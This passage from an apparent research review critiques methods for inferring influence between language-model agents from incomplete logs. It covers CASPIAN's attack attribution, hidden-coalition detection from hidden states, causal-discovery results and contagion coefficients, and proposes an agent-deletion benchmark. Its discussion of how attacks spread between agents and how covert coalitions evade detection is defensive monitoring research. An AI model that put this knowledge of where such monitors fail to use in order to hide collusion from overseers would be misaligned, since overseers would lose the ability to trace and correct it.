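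Conditioning on the target's history improved attack detection considerably. Across all settings, the AUROC for detecting whether an attack was under way was 0.906 for the full method, 0.797 without the target's history, and 0.806 with messages as the only channel. But a detector could score well on this measure even if many of its inferred links were false.

CASPIAN's *attribution* results are closer to influence inference. After detecting an attack, CASPIAN names the agent where the attack entered (the origin), the agent that most strengthened it (the amplifier) and the agent that carried it between parts of the group (the bridge).

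| Setting | Origin correct | Amplifier correct | Bridge correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS benchmark, AutoGen | 86.0% | 80.7% | 73.4% | 50.9% |
| ACIArena benchmark, debate | 72.8% | 68.9% | 65.0% | 32.6% |

The correct answers came from the attack specifications and execution logs. The amplifier, for example, was the agent whose corrupted outputs were reused by the most other agents. This shows where the corrupted material went, but only a replay could show whether the outcome would have been different without that agent.

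CASPIAN would probably accuse the wrong agent if an attack began with an unlogged one. It identifies the origin as the agent with the strongest outgoing influence when the attack begins, so it always names a logged agent. If the malicious instruction came from a supplier's unlogged agent, CASPIAN could blame the first logged agent that passed it on. Isolating that agent might still stop the attack, but the result would mislead an auditor who had to assign responsibility. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the effect of removing whole channels, but left partly observed systems to future work.

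CASPIAN needs to know the possible links in advance. In a 2026 study, researchers inferred communication links from agents' outputs with a mean AUC of 0.87, but they had to correct for similarity caused by agents sharing models.

### Shared inputs and hidden states

Two agents may behave alike without exchanging information, as the studies of correlated errors found. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, try to avoid this problem by measuring the mutual information between agents' *hidden states*, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. They then divide the agents into two groups so that relatively little of the total mutual information is between agents in different groups, and can divide each group again in the same way.

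The first experiment used twelve small feed-forward networks, which aren't language models. The networks formed three groups of four, and members of a group earned rewards for choosing the same action. The method separated one group cleanly from the other two in four of five repetitions. When two networks swapped groups during training, the method found the new groups every time.

For the negative control, Berg and colleagues trained twelve networks separately, with no shared rewards and no exchange of information. The four networks in each of three groups learned to imitate the same fixed rule. Given the same input, networks in the same group chose actions with an agreement of 0.984. Clustering the networks by behaviour recovered the three groups perfectly, falsely suggesting that their members had interacted. When each network instead received its own random input, the mutual information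 was almost the same within groups as between them, with a ratio of 1.01, and the method correctly found no groups.

This result is a strong reason not to infer influence from similar behaviour, but it doesn't show that hidden states solve the problem. Separate networks with independent inputs must have independent hidden states, whatever they have learned. The false groups reappeared when Berg and colleagues gave the networks shared inputs.

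The groups found in the successful experiment also reflect shared inputs. The networks exchanged no messages, and members of each group received the same target as part of their input. While the weights stay fixed, each network's hidden state depends only on its own input, so independent inputs would have made these groups disappear too. An unlogged agent that sent the same text to two logged agents would therefore make them look like a coalition.

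For the language-model test, Berg and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than separate agents. They gave the model prompts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden states at the four names as four agents. The method recovered the described teams in all five repetitions. When the prompt put Alice and Bob on a team but described Alice as working with Carol, the method followed the team labels. These results show how one model represents a description of teamwork, not whether deployed agents influence one another.

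An operator could usefully modify the control by giving each agent independent outside inputs while leaving the channels between agents open. Any remaining dependence would have to come from those channels or from something else that reached several agents, such as an unlogged agent. This test would require intervening on the inputs. It would also require access to hidden states, which outside auditors rarely have, although the operator could run the same test on outputs.

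### When PC finds a cause and FCI does not

Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, ran PC and FCI on data from language-model agents. Their variables summarized whole groups, so the graph shows possible causes of a correct answer rather than which agent influences which. Most of the variables measured *entropy*, a model's uncertainty about its next token. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and about 0.69 if it is evenly split between two tokens.

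The data consisted of 44,780 runs with five open models, on questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues reduced 245 features to 28 and added a variable for whether the final answer was correct. They also constrained the algorithms to follow the order of events, so that they couldn't infer that second-round features caused first-round ones or that correctness caused any feature.

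PC, which assumes no hidden causes, found four direct causes of correctness:

- the average entropy of the base model when it worked alone
- the total entropy in the first round
- the highest entropy of any token in the answer
- how much entropy varied from token to token in the first round, for the agent with the most variation.

FCI found only the first three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a hidden common cause, such as the question's difficulty, may explain the fourth.

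That is plausible, since a hard question could make both an agent's uncertainty more erratic and its answer more likely to be wrong. If none of the other features separated the two variables, PC would keep the edge between them. PC cannot represent a hidden cause, and the order of events rules out an arrow from correctness, so the edge would have to point to correctness.

The disagreement shows that inferring the fourth cause depends on PC's stronger assumptions or on a few test results, but it doesn't prove that there is a hidden cause. FCI may have drawn a bidirected edge, but most such edges were wrong in Ramsey and colleagues' larger simulation. It may instead have left a circle at one end of the edge, or one of its extra tests may have removed the edge.

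The other three causes are also uncertain, even though the two algorithms agree on them. Both algorithms begin with the same search and use the same tests on the same data, so they can easily share an error. The researchers also knew of several common causes that the 28 features didn't include, namely the model, the question and the way the agents were connected. The Qwen models generally had higher entropy than the LLaMA models and answered more questions correctly, so model family affects both sides of the supposed relationship between entropy and accuracy. Within each family, however, higher entropy went with lower accuracy.

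With 44,780 rows, a correlation of only about 0.012 is significant at the 1% level, so even a very weak hidden cause can keep an edge in place. The rows also aren't independent, since the same questions recur across models and arrangements of agents.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated the size of each effect and ran three checks. They added a random variable to the analysis, replaced the supposed cause with random numbers, and repeated the estimate on 80% of the data. They interpret the results as evidence of robustness to unmeasured confounding, but an estimate can pass all three checks even when there is no real effect. In the earlier example, H drives both A and B with strength 0.8, and A has no influence on B. The estimated effect of A on B stays at 0.64 when an unrelated variable is added, drops to about zero when random numbers replace A, and is about 0.64 on 80% of the rows.

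One of the three agreed causes, total first-round entropy, had almost no effect. The two methods that the paper treats as its main evidence estimated its effect at −0.007 and +0.056.

To study influence between agents, an analyst would need a column for each agent in each round. The group-level features would hide an unlogged agent, because its absence would only change the totals and measures of spread.

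### Measuring the effect of an evaluator

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) tried to measure influence between agents directly. Three agents, all running DeepSeek-chat, chose among five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or relying on evidence. In each round, one agent answered a task using two of these strategies, and another agent picked the better answer. The winning strategy's weight rose by 8% and the losing one's fell by 4%. Liu instructed one evaluator to prefer structured answers and another to prefer evidence, and gave a third neutral instructions.

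After 20 rounds, Liu computed a *contagion coefficient*, the distance between the agent's new and old weights divided by the size of the old weights. The six averages ranged from 0.143 to 0.304. The paper gives the number of repetitions behind them as two in its text but four in its table.

The coefficient measures how far the weights moved but not in which direction, so random verdicts also produce a positive value. Each round multiplies one weight by 1.08 and another by 0.96. If the five weights start equal and a coin decides every comparison, the coefficient is typically about 0.17 after 20 rounds.

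Liu ran this control and got similar values. In one comparison, the average coefficient was 0.169 for coin-flip evaluators and 0.149 for real ones (p = 0.589). In another, the averages were 0.134 and 0.202 (p = 0.180). Liu acknowledges that the individual coefficients can't be distinguished from noise, but argues that the whole matrix of coefficients still shows contagion, mainly because its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. However, the matrix has ones on its diagonal, so any positive coefficients between the agents guarantee this, as Liu concedes. The largest eigenvalue was about 1.19 for the coin-flip matrix and 1.39 for the real one, but this comparison uses only six coin-flip coefficients.

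Liu also reports that preferences fade along a chain of three evaluations, because the product of the three coefficients averaged 0.0126. But coin flips would give coefficients of 0.17, and multiplying three of those gives 0.005, so a small product is no evidence that a preference was passed on and then faded.

The evaluators influenced the agents, because their verdicts set the weights. But it remains unproven that an evaluator's preference spread to the agents it judged. A better test would randomly assign each agent a structured or an evidence-based evaluator, then compare the final weight on step-by-step reasoning. Even then, a second, unlogged evaluator could move the weights, and the analyst would attribute its effect to the logged one. The shared-store experiment measured influence much more cleanly, because giving the agents private stores removed the influence.

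### What a benchmark with deleted agents would contain

A benchmark for incomplete logs should start with complete logs of groups of agents. The experimenter can then delete agents from the data and check whether a method still gives the right answer. Jin and Huang did this with network alarms by removing one alarm type. One set of runs with ten agents would provide ten logs with one agent missing and 45 with two missing, without extra model calls.

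The answer key should list real influences, not just permitted messages. To find them, the experimenter should randomly withhold each channel, including shared files and tools, and record which agents change their behavior.

The answer key must also change with each deletion. Deleting a relay between two agents turns their indirect link into a direct edge, and deleting an agent that instructs both leaves them with a hidden common cause.

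Omitting one agent from a log can produce both correct and false arrows. In one of Zhao and colleagues' arrangements, three specialist agents send their answers to an orchestrator, and all three receive its feedback in the second round. If the orchestrator is missing from the log, an arrow from one specialist's first answer to another's second answer can be correct, because the orchestrator passed the information on. An arrow between two second-round answers would be false, because both specialists received the orchestrator's feedback but neither saw the other's second answer. Once someone has measured the real influences, these runs could serve as a small test of how deleting an agent from the log affects inference.

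The benchmark should vary which models the agents share while keeping the tasks and channels the same. A group could run on one model, on two, or on a different model for each agent. Every arrangement also needs runs in which the agents work alone on the same tasks. Any influence a method reports between agents in those runs is false, so the runs would show how often shared models and tasks are enough to produce false links. Berg and colleagues' control suggests that a method based on similar behaviour would do very badly here.

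The choice of deleted agent also matters, because deleting a hub linked to most of the group would test methods that handle widespread causes, while deleting an agent that instructs only two others would test FCI and the rank methods. For attack attribution, researchers could start with the runs that Venkatesh and colleagues used, delete the agent where the attack entered, and see which agent CASPIAN identifies as the source. A method that can return "none of the logged agents" should get credit for doing so.

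Overall accuracy would be a poor score. Suppose nine agents remain after the experimenter deletes a hub that instructed four of them. Five of their 36 pairs have a real direct link. A method that reports no links is right about 31 pairs, or 86%. Another method finds all five real links but also draws three false ones, all among the six pairs formed by the four agents the hub instructed. Its false-link rate is 3 in 31, or about 10%, across all unlinked pairs, but 50% among the pairs with a hidden common cause. The benchmark should report the false-link rate for pairs with a hidden common cause separately, along with the share of real links found and the share of pairs left undecided.

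Six pairs are too few to estimate a rate of 50% precisely, since the standard error is about 20 percentage points. Repeating the same group thousands of times wouldn't reduce this error, because every run has the same six pairs. With 100 different groups, the standard error would fall to about 2 points if the pairs were independent. Researchers should also choose each method's settings on separate groups, because the best threshold in Jin and Huang's simulations depended on whether anything was hidden.
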